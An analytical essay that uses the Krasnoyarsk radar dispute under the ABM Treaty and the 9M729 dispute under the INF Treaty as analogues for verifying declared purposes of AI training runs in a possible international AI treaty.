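# The Krasnoyarsk radar and 9M729 missile disputes as analogues for contested AI training purposes

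## How treaties separate permitted from forbidden items

Many arms control treaties allow an item for one use and forbid it for another. A treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would probably have to do the same. Suppose such a treaty forbids states to train AI models for offensive cyber operations but allows them to train models for medicine. One state declares that its latest large training run is for permitted uses, and another state says it is not. Both governments are looking at the same buildings and chips, and the treaty has to give them a way to settle which of them is right.

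No such treaty is in force, but Washington and Moscow have twice had a similar argument about other hardware. In 1983 American satellites found the Soviet Union building a large phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically and can follow many objects at once, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet Union said the radar would track satellites. The United States said it was meant to warn of missile attack, and that the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, allowed new radars of that kind only at the country's edge. Thirty years later the United States began telling Russia that one of its ground-launched cruise missiles, the 9M729, had a range between 500 and 5,500 km, which the INF Treaty of 1987 banned. Russia said the missile could not fly 500 km, and the treaty ended in 2019 with the dispute unresolved.

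No court ruled on either case. The Krasnoyarsk dispute was about what the radar was for, while the 9M729 dispute was about what the missile could do. The questions differed because the negotiators had written the two treaties differently.

### Training runs and how to count them

Today's AI models learn from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. A model consists of layers of simple connected units, and the strengths of the connections, called weights, determine what it produces. A training run is the computation that sets those weights. Software repeatedly feeds the model data, measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights to reduce them. The first and most computationally intensive stage is pre-training, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model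 on narrower material, such as a large collection of radiological images, in a step called fine-tuning.

The usual measure of a run's size is FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total for a run is the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the number of seconds. Take 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds:

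10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps records of AI training, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and finds that the runs behind leading language models have grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. FLOP measures the total computation in a run, while FLOP/s measures speed, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that a treaty could set its limit in either unit. A limit on total FLOP restricts the run itself, whereas a limit on FLOP/s restricts the cluster of chips, and a cluster half the size can reach the same total in twice the time.

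The total FLOP used to train a model doesn't show what the model is for. Developers pre-train on text, images and other data from across the internet, and the resulting model can summarise documents, write code or answer chemistry questions. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, contrasts this with chemical weapons. The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, so an inspector who finds it has found a violation, but a cluster of AI chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. According to Epoch AI, developers may also use the same data centre to experiment on models, train them and run them for customers.

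A declaration that a run is "for medicine" therefore contains two claims. The first is about what the chips are computing now, which inspectors might in principle be able to check with better instruments. The second is about what the owner will do with the finished model. Even an owner who makes the declaration sincerely may fine-tune the model for something else a year later.

### Four ways to draw the line

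The most direct way to separate permitted from forbidden items is by declared purpose, meaning what the owner says the item is for. Treaties usually do this through a purpose exception, a clause that allows an otherwise forbidden item if it serves a named use. Knife laws often work the same way. Carrying a long blade through town is an offence unless the carrier is, for example, a cook on the way to work. A police officer who stops the cook can see the knife but has to judge the reason for carrying it from the cook's clothes, the time of day and the cook's explanation. A purpose exception spares legitimate users and stays close to what the parties worry about. Its weakness is that only the owner knows the item's real purpose, so everyone else has to infer it.

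Some treaty clauses separate permitted from forbidden items by a visible feature such as location, size or number, regardless of the item's purpose. One example is the requirement that early-warning radars stand on a country's periphery and face outward. Such features are easy to check, but they are only a proxy for danger, so the rule can forbid harmless items and permit dangerous ones.

A type rule forbids every item of a kind once the owner has tested one of them in a forbidden way, whatever the rest are used for. Product safety recalls work in roughly the same way. When one child's car seat fails a crash test, the regulator withdraws every seat of that model, including those never used on the road. The advantage for a treaty is that the other side has to catch only one test, after which copies that look the same count as the same type. Disputes then tend to be about what "the same" means,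 because an owner can always say that an altered version is a new model.

Finally, a capability rule forbids an item for what it can do, whatever its owner intends. Under the INF Treaty's range limits, a missile able to fly a banned distance was illegal even if its crew would only ever aim it at nearby targets. Someone must still establish what the item can do, and the owner usually has the best measurements.

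Treaties mix these methods, sometimes within a sentence. The ABM Treaty, for example, defined a missile-defence radar by its role or, alternatively, by its type. Both the ABM and INF treaties also made exceptions for particular purposes, but neither relied on a stated purpose alone. In the Reagan Library's text of the INF Treaty (1987), each side could go on launching research boosters that might otherwise have counted as banned missiles, provided that it used them only for research and development. The treaty added conditions that an outsider could count or photograph. Each side could have no more than 35 launchers for such boosters, the launchers had to be fixed, above ground and at listed sites, and the owner had to give ten days' notice of every launch. The treaty exempted those sites from inspection, so compliance had to be judged mostly by the visible conditions. The ABM Treaty likewise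 let each side keep extra launchers for development and testing, but only within agreed test ranges and never more than fifteen.

Proposals for AI treaties have also mostly avoided purpose. They start from a compute threshold, a total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) above which the treaty would forbid, license or monitor a training run. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say they would rather restrict dangerous development directly, but they consider the science of AI safety too immature to define it, so they use the amount of pre-training compute as a proxy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that even if inspectors can prove that a run stayed below the threshold, somebody still has to show separately that the threshold addresses the original worry.

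### What a state can see from outside

All four kinds of rule depend on evidence, and in both disputes the accusing government had to gather most of it from a distance. Diplomats call a state's own remote monitoring systems its national technical means. These include satellites that photograph the ground, radars that track missile tests, and antennas that pick up the signals a missile sends to its engineers in flight. Under the ABM Treaty, each party promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or use deliberate concealment to defeat them, though it did not have to change its ordinary construction practices. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses against interference and seven against concealment in a database of 33 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. These clauses were all in bilateral agreements.

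Remote monitoring works best on things that are large, outdoors or in flight. A photograph shows a radar's location, size and orientation, but not what its operators intend to do with the signals. Tracking a missile test shows how far the missile flew, which may be less than its maximum range. Monitors can infer a purpose only when it affects something they can observe, such as the direction an antenna has to face.

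According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the first American and Soviet limits relied largely on satellites, while later ones also required each side to declare its weapons and admit inspectors. Under the INF Treaty, about thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. But those inspections ended in 2001, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, well before the 9M729 became an issue.

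AI data centres are in some respects easy to detect. They need enormous cooling equipment, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* calls hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested the method on two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and in Memphis, Tennessee. The images showed the halls, the power equipment and the pace of construction, but not the chips inside. In places they contradicted the companies' announcements.

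States can use satellites to check that a declared data centre exists and is the declared size, but not to tell a medical model from a cyberweapon. Closer measurements may not be enough either. Scher and Thiergart expect that it will be difficult to work out what chips are doing from signs such as power consumption when their owner is a state trying to deceive. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* reflects this by listing national technical means and separately defining "chip-use verification", which covers methods that distinguish acceptable from prohibited activity on particular chips.

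### Who decides

The ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty each set up a bilateral compliance commission, a standing body in which delegations from the two parties discuss doubts about each other's conduct. Neither treaty has an article that sends disputes to a court. The ABM Treaty set up the Standing Consultative Commission. Each country sent a commissioner, an executive officer and a delegation, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The parties were to consider questions of compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", and to supply information voluntarily. The commission could not impose sanctions. The INF Treaty set up the Special Verification Commission, which met whenever either side asked.

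A commission made up of the accuser and the accused can find that a violation took place only if the accused agrees. It can still help when the dispute comes from a misunderstanding or concerns something the owner can easily give up. According to an account of the ABM Treaty's early years on the Danish site Fredsakademiet, in each case the United States raised, the Soviet activity stopped or further information eased the concern. The commission can do little when the accused state denies the facts and wants to keep the item. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes a November 2016 meeting of the INF commission at which both sides aired their complaints and made no progress. Treaties with many members more often give inspection to a neutral institution, whose findings, Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue,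 are harder to dismiss as political.

A state that remains convinced of a violation can turn to the general law of treaties. Under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, signed in 1969, a material breach of a bilateral treaty entitles the other party to end the treaty or suspend it in whole or in part. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty without legal ground or violates a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". This definition covers the importance of the provision but not the size of the violation. If the treaty has many members, as an AI treaty might, the others can end it over a material breach only by unanimous agreement, although a member specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.

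The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is less helpful on who decides whether a breach occurred. The complaining state must give notice and normally wait three months before acting. If the accused state objects and they find no solution within a year, either may request a panel of five conciliators, whose report is not binding. A state that knows the facts can also lose the right to invoke the breach if its conduct shows that it accepts the treaty as still in force. The United States never ratified the Convention, though it regards much of it as customary law, so Moscow could not have required it to follow even this procedure.

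Both treaties also let a party withdraw on six months' notice by stating that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and that party alone decided whether they had. President George W. Bush used this clause to take the United States out of the ABM Treaty in 2002, and he did not need to show that Russia had violated it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)* gives the reason as a wish to develop missile defences that the treaty prohibited.

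## What the Krasnoyarsk radar was built to do

In 1972 a defence against ballistic missiles consisted of interceptor missiles, their launchers, and radars to find the incoming warheads and steer the interceptors towards them. The ABM Treaty let each country keep a small defence, at first in two areas with up to 100 interceptors each. It forbade either country to defend its whole national territory or to provide a "base" for such a defence. When the State Department (1972) submitted the treaty to President Nixon, it explained that radars could form such a base even if a country had deployed them for another purpose.

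Radars mattered because they took the longest to build. According to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, the instructions that President Reagan approved for the American delegation to the treaty's 1988 review, the negotiators had recognised large phased-array radars as the "long-lead time elements" of a territorial defence. Work on the early-warning radar at Pechora, in the far north of European Russia, began in September 1975, and the radar went into operation in 1984, five years late (Podvig 2002, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*). A country that already had large radars across its territory would have finished the slow part of a national defence and might add the interceptors before its rival could respond.

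A limit on missile-defence radars alone would have left a gap, because early-warning radars also track warheads in flight. The treaty defined missile-defence radars as those built and deployed for a missile-defence role, or of a type later tested in one. The State Department explained to Nixon that this role included tracking targets and controlling missiles but not early warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) includes an American statement from July 1970 about the Soviet early-warning radars of the day, which NATO called Hen House. The American delegation considered that these radars had "a significant ABM potential" because they could detect and track warheads at great distances. The negotiators therefore wrote two further rules for radars that were not officially part of any missile defence.

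### Article VI(b) and Agreed Statement F

In Article VI(b), each country promised to deploy new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". Both governments wanted to keep early warning, and the State Department told Nixon that this siting would minimise the help such radars could give to defending the interior. A flat phased array can track only what is in front of it. If it stands on the coast and faces the sea, warheads heading for an inland target fly over it and leave its view in the last minutes of their flight, when interceptors most need guidance. A radar deep inside the country can track those warheads for longer and is harder for an attacker to destroy first.

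Agreed Statement F, which the heads of the two delegations initialled on the day the treaty was signed, bars the parties from deploying any phased-array radar above a certain size except for five uses.

| Permitted use | Where the radar may stand |
|---|---|
| Missile defence | Inside a permitted missile-defence area |
| Testing of missile defences | At an agreed test range |
| Early warning of missile attack | On the periphery, facing outward |
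| Tracking objects in outer space | No condition |
| National technical means of verification | No condition |

The treaty restricted where radars for missile defence, testing and early warning could stand, which a satellite can check, but it set no location for radars used for space tracking or verification. Under Statement F alone, a government could therefore put a radar of any size anywhere in its territory by declaring that it was for tracking satellites. Article VI(b) prevented this if the radar was also for early warning, because such a radar had to stand on the periphery whatever else it did, but somebody first had to establish that early warning was one of its purposes.

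### Three million watt-square-metres

Statement F measures a radar's size by its "potential", the mean power it emits in watts multiplied by the area of its antenna in square metres. The mean is taken over time, including the gaps between pulses. More power makes a stronger signal, and a larger antenna collects more of the echo. A radar that must search a given part of the sky in a given time needs sixteen times the potential to double its range, because the potential required rises with the fourth power of the range.

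The negotiators took the limit of three million from the Missile Site Radar, the smaller of two large missile-defence radars that the United States was then building near Grand Forks, North Dakota. By this measure, any phased array above the limit was more powerful than a radar designed for missile defence.

The radar at Krasnoyarsk was of a Soviet design called Daryal, which NATO knew as Pechora after the first site. Podvig describes it as two antennas in separate buildings, 0.5 to 1.5 km apart. The transmitter measures 30 by 40 m and the receiver 80 by 80 m. They work at wavelengths of 1.5 to 2 m and cover a sector of about 110 degrees. Taking the smaller antenna, the limit works out as follows:

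30 m × 40 m = 1,200 m²

3,000,000 ÷ 1,200 = 2,500 W

If the calculation used the receiver's area of 6,400 m² instead of the transmitter's, the radar would reach the limit at about 470 W.

A Daryal's actual power was far higher. Russian press reports put its electricity consumption at about 50 megawatts. This is not the same as emitted power, since computers, cooling and losses account for much of it, and Krasnoyarsk was to have a later version, the Daryal-U, with reportedly half as many transmitter modules. But the comparison survives very cautious assumptions. Suppose that the Krasnoyarsk radar would have consumed only 25 megawatts and emitted only one hundredth of that as signal:

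25,000,000 W × 0.01 × 1,200 m² = 300,000,000

This is a hundred times the limit. To stay within it, the radar would have had to convert less than 0.01 percent of its electricity into signal.

The threshold therefore separated large radars from small ones but was of little use for telling large radars apart. Any phased array able to watch for missiles thousands of kilometres away exceeded it, and the State Department pointed out in 1988 that lawful early-warning radars could exceed it too. Whether a large radar was lawful depended on its purpose and location.

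### The American case

The American delegates to the 1988 review were instructed to go through the five permitted uses in turn and argue that the radar fitted none of them. The instructions were written to make the American case aloud to the Soviet side, but Moscow could have disputed most of the facts in them, and outsiders could partly check those facts.

The radar stood near the town of Abalakovo, north of the city of Krasnoyarsk. The site was neither a permitted missile-defence area nor an agreed test range. It was more than 700 km from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and the radar faced north-east across Siberia, towards a stretch of border 4,600 km away. If the radar was for early warning, it clearly broke Article VI(b), but its purpose was disputed.

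One piece of evidence that the Krasnoyarsk radar was built for early warning was its resemblance to phased arrays that the Soviet side had already described as early-warning radars. Resemblance alone does not prove much, because engineers may use one design for two jobs. But Podvig, working later with Russian sources, found that the radars were similar because they belonged to the same programme. In September 1979 the Soviet government approved a plan for the next stage of its early-warning network, which included several new Daryal radars, one of them near Krasnoyarsk.

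The antenna's tilt was stronger evidence of the radar's purpose. A phased array steers its beam without moving, but it works best along its boresight, the line at right angles to its face. The area it presents to a target shrinks away from that line, falling to half at 60 degrees. Builders therefore point the face at the part of the sky they care about most, and they can't easily re-aim it once the concrete is poured. According to the State Department, the Krasnoyarsk face was best suited to watching the horizon at long range, where missiles first appear. A radar for following satellites would do better looking higher. Soviet officials had suggested that the beam's electrical axis would point at a different elevation from the physical one. The Americans replied that this did not change the physical axis. That seems right as far as it goes, since raising the beam electronically would involve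 some loss of performance.

Krasnoyarsk faced the north-eastern approaches, which the other Soviet radars left uncovered. The subtitle of the CIA's *The Krasnoyarsk Radar* (1986) described it as "closing the final gap in coverage". Podvig agrees that the radar was meant to cover this direction, though he thinks the gap mattered little. The only American missiles that could have come through it were the C-4 missiles on submarines in the Pacific, which could not destroy hardened military targets and so were an unlikely choice for a disarming first strike. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* (April 1985), by the physicist Michael Lewis, gave a reason for Soviet planners to think otherwise. The United States was due to put the much more accurate D-5 missile on its submarines shortly after the radar's expected completion. The Soviet Union kept about three-quarters of its strategic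 warheads on land-based missiles, and Lewis calculated that the D-5 and existing American missiles could together destroy over 95 per cent of those missiles. A few minutes' warning would let the Soviet Union launch them before they were hit.

The remaining American arguments were that the radar suited its declared purpose badly. It could not watch spacecraft from the existing Soviet launch sites as they entered orbit or landed, or follow satellites launched from Vandenberg in California on their first orbit. The State Department conceded that the radar might track some satellites in medium to high orbits, but said that these would seldom cross its field of view and that other Soviet radars were better placed to follow them. The Americans could calculate this from the radar's position, direction and tilt and the published or observed orbits of satellites, without knowing anything about its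 electronics.

Some Americans overstated the case against the radar. Gertz (1985), in *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, described a secret American report of 1984 that, by Gertz's account, ruled out both early warning and space tracking as the radar's purpose. The argument against early warning was that a radar on the north-eastern border would have given six more minutes' notice of an attack. An inland site does delay detection, because of the curve of the Earth. An object 1,000 km up first comes over a radar's horizon at a distance of about 3,400 km, so a warhead at that height, approaching from the north-east, would already have been more than 1,000 km inside the Soviet border when Krasnoyarsk detected it. But the radar could still have given some warning, and the same report said it filled "the last remaining gap" in Soviet coverage against missiles. The inland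 site can also be explained by cost, since one radar near Siberia's railways and power lines was cheaper than two in the remote north-east. Gertz also quoted the space scientist Robert Jastrow, who argued that the radar could not follow Soviet launches because the space centre lay to the east of it. The main Soviet launch sites are in fact far to the west of Krasnoyarsk, and the better argument is that the radar faced away from them.

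### The Soviet case for space tracking

The Soviet Union said that the radar "had the specific mission of tracking objects in outer space". According to Gertz, Viktor Starodubov, the Soviet representative on the treaty's consultative commission, gave this answer in 1983 and added that the radar would monitor the flights and landings of manned Soviet spacecraft and help to verify that countries were keeping their obligations in outer space. He was thus claiming both of the uses for which Statement F did not restrict a radar's location.

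The Soviet claim that the radar was for space surveillance had more truth in it than the United States acknowledged. A missile warhead spends most of its flight above the atmosphere, where it looks much like a satellite on radar, so computers have to work out whether its path will meet the ground. Soviet engineers had long used the same hardware to detect missiles and track satellites. Podvig traces the first early-warning radars to the Dnestr, a space-surveillance design that the engineers modified. The 1972 draft plan for an integrated early-warning system made space surveillance an important second role for its radars, and called for all existing and future stations to work together to track objects and compute their orbits. Podvig concludes that the Krasnoyarsk radar "would certainly have been used for space-surveillance purposes".

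So the declared purpose was probably real, but it did not make the radar lawful, because Statement F and Article VI(b) were separate promises and the radar had to satisfy both. Tracking satellites could exempt it from Statement F's ban on large phased arrays, but Article VI(b) has no exemption for an early-warning radar that also tracks satellites. Such an exemption would have let Moscow put its next early-warning radar wherever it liked, since by Podvig's account every Soviet early-warning radar had some space-tracking work.

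The State Department described the Soviet position as a claim that the radar would perform "exclusively a spacetrack role". The word "exclusively" mattered because claiming that space tracking was one of the radar's roles would have been easy to defend but would not have justified the radar under the treaty. The Soviet Union had to deny any early-warning role, and the evidence on tilt, direction and coverage was strongest against that denial. An internal Soviet note of December 1986, which George Washington University has published, acknowledged that the radar contradicted Article VI(b) nearly three years before Moscow admitted it in public.

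Podvig gives a slightly different reason for calling the radar unlawful. He writes that it was of the same type as the acknowledged early-warning radars at Pechora and Gabala, and therefore should have counted as one. This is persuasive as a judgement about the radar's purpose, but it goes a little beyond the treaty's text. The ABM Treaty had a type rule only for components "tested in an ABM mode", and Article VI(b) describes radars by their purpose, "for early warning". A Soviet lawyer could have replied that two identical radars may lawfully serve different purposes. The Americans needed evidence of this particular radar's purpose, and its likeness to the others was part of that evidence.

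### Early warning or battle management

Public argument about Krasnoyarsk often failed to distinguish early warning from battle management, which means tracking warheads precisely enough to direct interceptors at them. The evidence against space tracking doesn't settle which of these the radar was for. Its face was tilted towards the horizon and pointed at a gap in coverage, as one would expect of an early-warning radar, but this would also be useful to a missile defence.

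American officials disagreed about how well the radar suited anti-ballistic missile (ABM) battle management. The disagreement became public in January 1986, when *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reported on a newly published record of congressional hearings. In written answers to Senator William Proxmire, Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, said that radars of this kind "appear less suitable for ABM battle management to some analysts than to other analysts". A defence that relied on a few such radars might not be worth having, because they were large, fixed installations that an enemy could attack directly. They were also potentially susceptible to nuclear blackout, in which explosions high in the atmosphere leave clouds of charged particles that absorb and bend radio waves.

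Blackout is worse at long wavelengths, and the Daryal's were very long for a battle-management radar. They also made its beam broad. A beam spreads by roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna, which for the Daryal's receiver gives

1.5 m ÷ 80 m ≈ 0.019 radians

or a beam nearly 40 km wide at a distance of 2,000 km. For comparison, Podvig lists the Don-2N, the battle-management radar of Moscow's missile defence, with a wavelength of about a centimetre and a receiver 16 m across, so its beam at the same distance would be little more than 1 km wide. A radar can locate a target more finely than the width of its beam by comparing echoes, and this calculation doesn't show that a Daryal could never have helped interceptors. It does suggest why some analysts doubted that it would direct them by itself.

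The radar could also have supported a missile defence indirectly, by passing its tracks to other radars that would direct the interceptors. Lawrence Gershwin, the CIA's national intelligence officer for strategic programmes, had told the same hearings in June 1985 that its tracking data could be used "to feed an ABM system". He added that this did not necessarily mean the Soviet Union intended to build a nationwide defence. Used this way, the radar would do exactly what an early-warning radar does, and whether it belonged to a missile defence would depend on what its owner had connected to it. Radars built for missile defence could also take on early warning. Podvig records that the Don-2N, built for battle management, joined the early-warning network around 1989 and took over that role from two older missile-defence radars.

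The type rule could not settle the matter either. In April 1972 the American delegation had listed the events that would show a radar to be "tested in an ABM mode". For example, the radar might track a target re-entering the atmosphere on the flight path of a strategic missile, or take measurements while an interceptor was tested at the same range. The unfinished radar at Krasnoyarsk had taken no measurements, and the American brief of 1988 does not claim that another Daryal had ever taken part in such a test. The brief calls Krasnoyarsk "at least an early warning radar", with an inherent potential to support missile defence. That was enough, because an early-warning radar in that place was unlawful whether or not it could also direct interceptors.

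The Soviet Union had proposed a more technical approach, classifying radars into types by their parameters and characteristics. The State Department instructed its delegates to refuse because it believed that comparing individual parameters or physical features, as observed by satellites and other remote sensors, would yield "only ambiguous conclusions" and would not clearly distinguish missile-defence radars from early-warning ones. The delegates were told to say that a radar's role had to be judged from a broader picture, including the other systems it might work with.

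This is consistent with the rest of the American case, which relied on the tilt of an antenna and the radar's likeness to others, because the two concern different questions. Tilt, direction and field of view can show that a radar is poorly placed to follow satellites and well placed to watch for missiles. They are much weaker evidence of whether anybody will connect it to interceptors. Even to judge what the radar was well placed to do, the Americans relied on several features that pointed the same way, plus a map of the other Soviet radars.

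There is still reason to be wary of the American refusal. The same instructions barred delegates from comparing the technical parameters of the United States' own early-warning radars with those of another American radar, and Washington was then defending the replacement of its radars at Thule and Fylingdales against Soviet complaints. An agreed table of characteristics would have constrained both sides. The "broader picture" is also a difficult standard of proof for the accused country to answer. If suspicion rests partly on its air-defence missiles, its other radars and its test programme, it cannot settle the matter by opening the one radar to inspection. On the technical point, though, the Americans seem to have been right. Even with the CIA's resources, Gates's analysts differed over how suitable such radars were for battle management.

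### Violation or military danger

People who agreed that the radar was unlawful still disagreed about how much it mattered. Gordon found many critics of the Reagan administration's arms control policies who accepted that it broke the treaty, while officials inside the administration were still debating its military use. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, said that such radars "constitute the foundation for any system of territorial defense". The 1988 instructions called Krasnoyarsk a significant violation of a central element of the treaty, and said that the whole pattern of Soviet activity, including work on air-defence missiles and fast-reloading launchers, suggested that Moscow might be preparing a national defence. Gates remained concerned about the Soviet potential to deploy such a defence, but emphasised how vulnerable its main radars would be.

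Lewis took a position between these. He thought the radar was a clear violation. It could not protect missile silos or cities by itself, but he thought that with interceptors and smaller radars added, it might survive long enough to protect some Soviet silos, though not cities. He also imagined that Moscow might stop building a few months before completion and use the radar as a bargaining chip, threatening to leave the treaty quickly unless Washington made concessions over the new submarine missiles.

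These disagreements did not affect the legal question, because Article VI(b) applies whether or not a particular radar is dangerous. The negotiators had deliberately restricted the component that takes longest to build, so any violation would come some years before the danger. Lewis's article in The Christian Science Monitor described this as a success for the treaty, since cheating became visible long before it could matter militarily. The drawback is that the accuser has to press a serious complaint about a building that cannot yet do anything. In August 1985, two years after American officials first raised Krasnoyarsk with Moscow, Gertz wrote that the radar was expected to begin operating in 1988, which still left time to get the violation reversed.

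## How the Krasnoyarsk dispute was argued and settled

The Soviet Union could have lawfully built its north-eastern early-warning radar at a site such as Norilsk, north of the Arctic Circle, but it chose Krasnoyarsk. *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), by the American analyst Michael Krepon in Arms Control Wonk, explains the choice using *The Big Five* (1995), by Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, who both played important parts in Soviet arms control. Norilsk had brutal weather and no infrastructure to support construction. After much internal debate, the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff tipped the decision towards Krasnoyarsk. Savel'yev and Detinov call the economic rationale "the determining factor" and say that nobody foresaw the political trouble. Krepon adds that the Soviet Union could publicly explain the radar as a space-tracking station because this was "not entirely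 false".

Savel'yev and Detinov were insiders writing after the radar had become an embarrassment, and saving money is a more forgivable motive than preparing a forbidden missile defence. But an American official had independently made much the same calculation in early 1985. The official said in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* that the Soviet Union could have complied "at somewhat higher cost", and that its failure to do so meant the treaty had low priority in Moscow. Both accounts may well be right.

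American satellites first detected the site in July 1983. Analysts concluded that construction had been under way for several years, and the Los Angeles Times attributed the late detection to cloud and the long Arctic night. The newspaper expected the radar to start operating in 1987. Some of the years of warning that the treaty was meant to provide had passed before the site was detected.

### A complaint to the commission

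The United States took its complaint to the Standing Consultative Commission in Geneva, where General Richard Ellis, a former head of Strategic Air Command, was the US commissioner. According to Gertz, Ellis told his Soviet counterpart, Starodubov, that the radar broke the rule on early-warning radars, and asked for construction to stop until the two governments had resolved the dispute. Starodubov called the charge "groundless", refused to stop construction and said the radar was for space tracking, an explanation Ellis rejected.

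The Soviet side gave the commission only a declared purpose for the radar. The commission had no inspectors to test this claim and no power to order the pause that Ellis wanted. Construction therefore continued while the delegations disagreed, and each year of work gave Moscow more to lose by stopping.

The American finding nevertheless became firmer. In 1984 the Reagan administration considered the radar "almost certainly" a violation, and in February 1985 it told Congress that the violation was definite. The new intelligence Gertz reports from this period, such as the discovery of six large silos, concerned a possible nationwide defence and gave no further evidence of what this radar was for.

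Some officials in Washington wanted to scrap the commission. Richard Perle called it "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" and said the problem was violations. He argued, with the support of Paul Nitze, the administration's chief arms adviser, that President Carter's government had settled earlier complaints by accepting what the Soviet Union had done. But the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation only if it was for early warning, which the Soviet side denied, and calling it a violation did not help the commission establish that it was one.

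### What Moscow knew

In October 1985 the Soviet Union offered to stop building the Krasnoyarsk radar if the United States cancelled its plans for new radars in Greenland and Britain, which Moscow considered unlawful. Washington refused, saying the treaty allowed its radars. Moscow repeated the offer a year later, still without conceding anything about the Krasnoyarsk radar's purpose.

At least one Soviet official had conceded in an internal note that the radar contradicted Article VI(b). Vitaly Katayev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote the short reference note on 24 December 1986. According to George Washington University's translation, he reasoned that the antenna faced into Soviet territory, instead of outward, in order to cover the north-eastern direction of missile threat. He thus admitted the radar's early-warning purpose as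 well as its orientation. About space tracking, he wrote only that Soviet officials had given the Americans numerous explanations, which the Americans disputed.

The note shows that the radar's owners could answer the question American analysts were trying to answer with satellites, though it doesn't show who else read it or whether Starodubov knew in 1983 that his explanation was false.

Neither government changed its public position. By March 1987 President Reagan had reported the violation to Congress six times, according to a speech in the Congressional Record's *Introduction of Bills and Joint Resolutions* (1987), and Soviet officials had rebutted the charge in public and through private diplomatic channels. In April *Jane's Defence Weekly* printed a photograph of the site from a Swedish company that sold satellite images. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that the photograph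 appeared to confirm the American charge. It let the public see that the radar was far inland, but the two governments had never disagreed about its location.

### Four hours inside the radar

In September 1987 the Soviet Union let a group of Americans into the Krasnoyarsk radar's buildings. The visit grew out of contacts between Soviet scientists and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental and arms control group. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* lists three Democratic congressmen, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, along with two scientists and four congressional staff, including Anthony Battista, an electronics expert. They were the first Westerners on the site and spent about four hours there. They saw several floors of the receiver building and two of the transmitter building, took about 1,000 photographs and more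 than two hours of video, and brought back concrete samples.

The visitors described the construction as shoddy and at least two years from completion. They saw none of the reinforced concrete that would protect a radar from a nuclear blast, and concluded that the radar was unlikely ever to be used in a missile defence. They announced that it did not violate the ABM Treaty "at this time".

Moody considered each possible purpose separately in the Christian Science Monitor's *A visit to Krasnoyarsk*. He thought battle management very unlikely, because the buildings were not hardened and the radar would work at the wrong frequency. He also doubted the Soviet explanation that the radar was for tracking satellites, because its direction and frequency were poorly suited to that. Early warning suited the location best, but Moody believed that an early-warning radar should also be hardened and have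 its own power supply, and he had seen signs of neither. The lack of hardening was therefore weaker evidence than the headlines implied, since it counted against battle management, the most alarming American theory, but also somewhat against early warning, which turned out to be the radar's actual purpose.

The words "at this time" depended on how Moody read the verb "deploy" in Article VI(b) of the treaty. Moody took it to mean that the violation would come when the radar was fully deployed, about two years later. A year after the visit, the Soviet delegation still referred to a radar "which does not yet exist". The United States held that a violation begins when deployment begins, and applied this view to two other Soviet radars that were not yet working. The American reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because a rule that applied only to finished radars would give no warning.

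Charles Redman, the State Department's spokesman, said the department saw no evidence to alter its conclusion and that only dismantlement would resolve the matter. He called the visit a small but welcome step towards openness, but cautioned against drawing conclusions from a single tour, saying that "these kinds of tours are no substitute for effective verification". He also noted that Moscow wanted good publicity before a meeting of foreign ministers the following week.

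Redman had a political interest in playing the visit down, but inspecting the building couldn't have settled what the radar was for anyway. The radar wasn't operating yet, so the visitors could inspect concrete, floors and empty rooms but couldn't watch it search the sky, see where its operators sent the data or read their orders. The features that best indicated its purpose were its position, tilt and direction, which the Americans had measured from outside. George Shultz, the secretary of state, later told the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, that the visit had merely confirmed what Washington already knew, that a large phased-array radar was being built there.

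### Offers to dismantle the equipment

Viktor Karpov, the Soviet foreign ministry's chief arms control official, said Moscow had stopped construction in October 1987 and called the halt a gesture of good will. The Americans acknowledged only a slowdown and said that even a complete freeze would not correct the violation.

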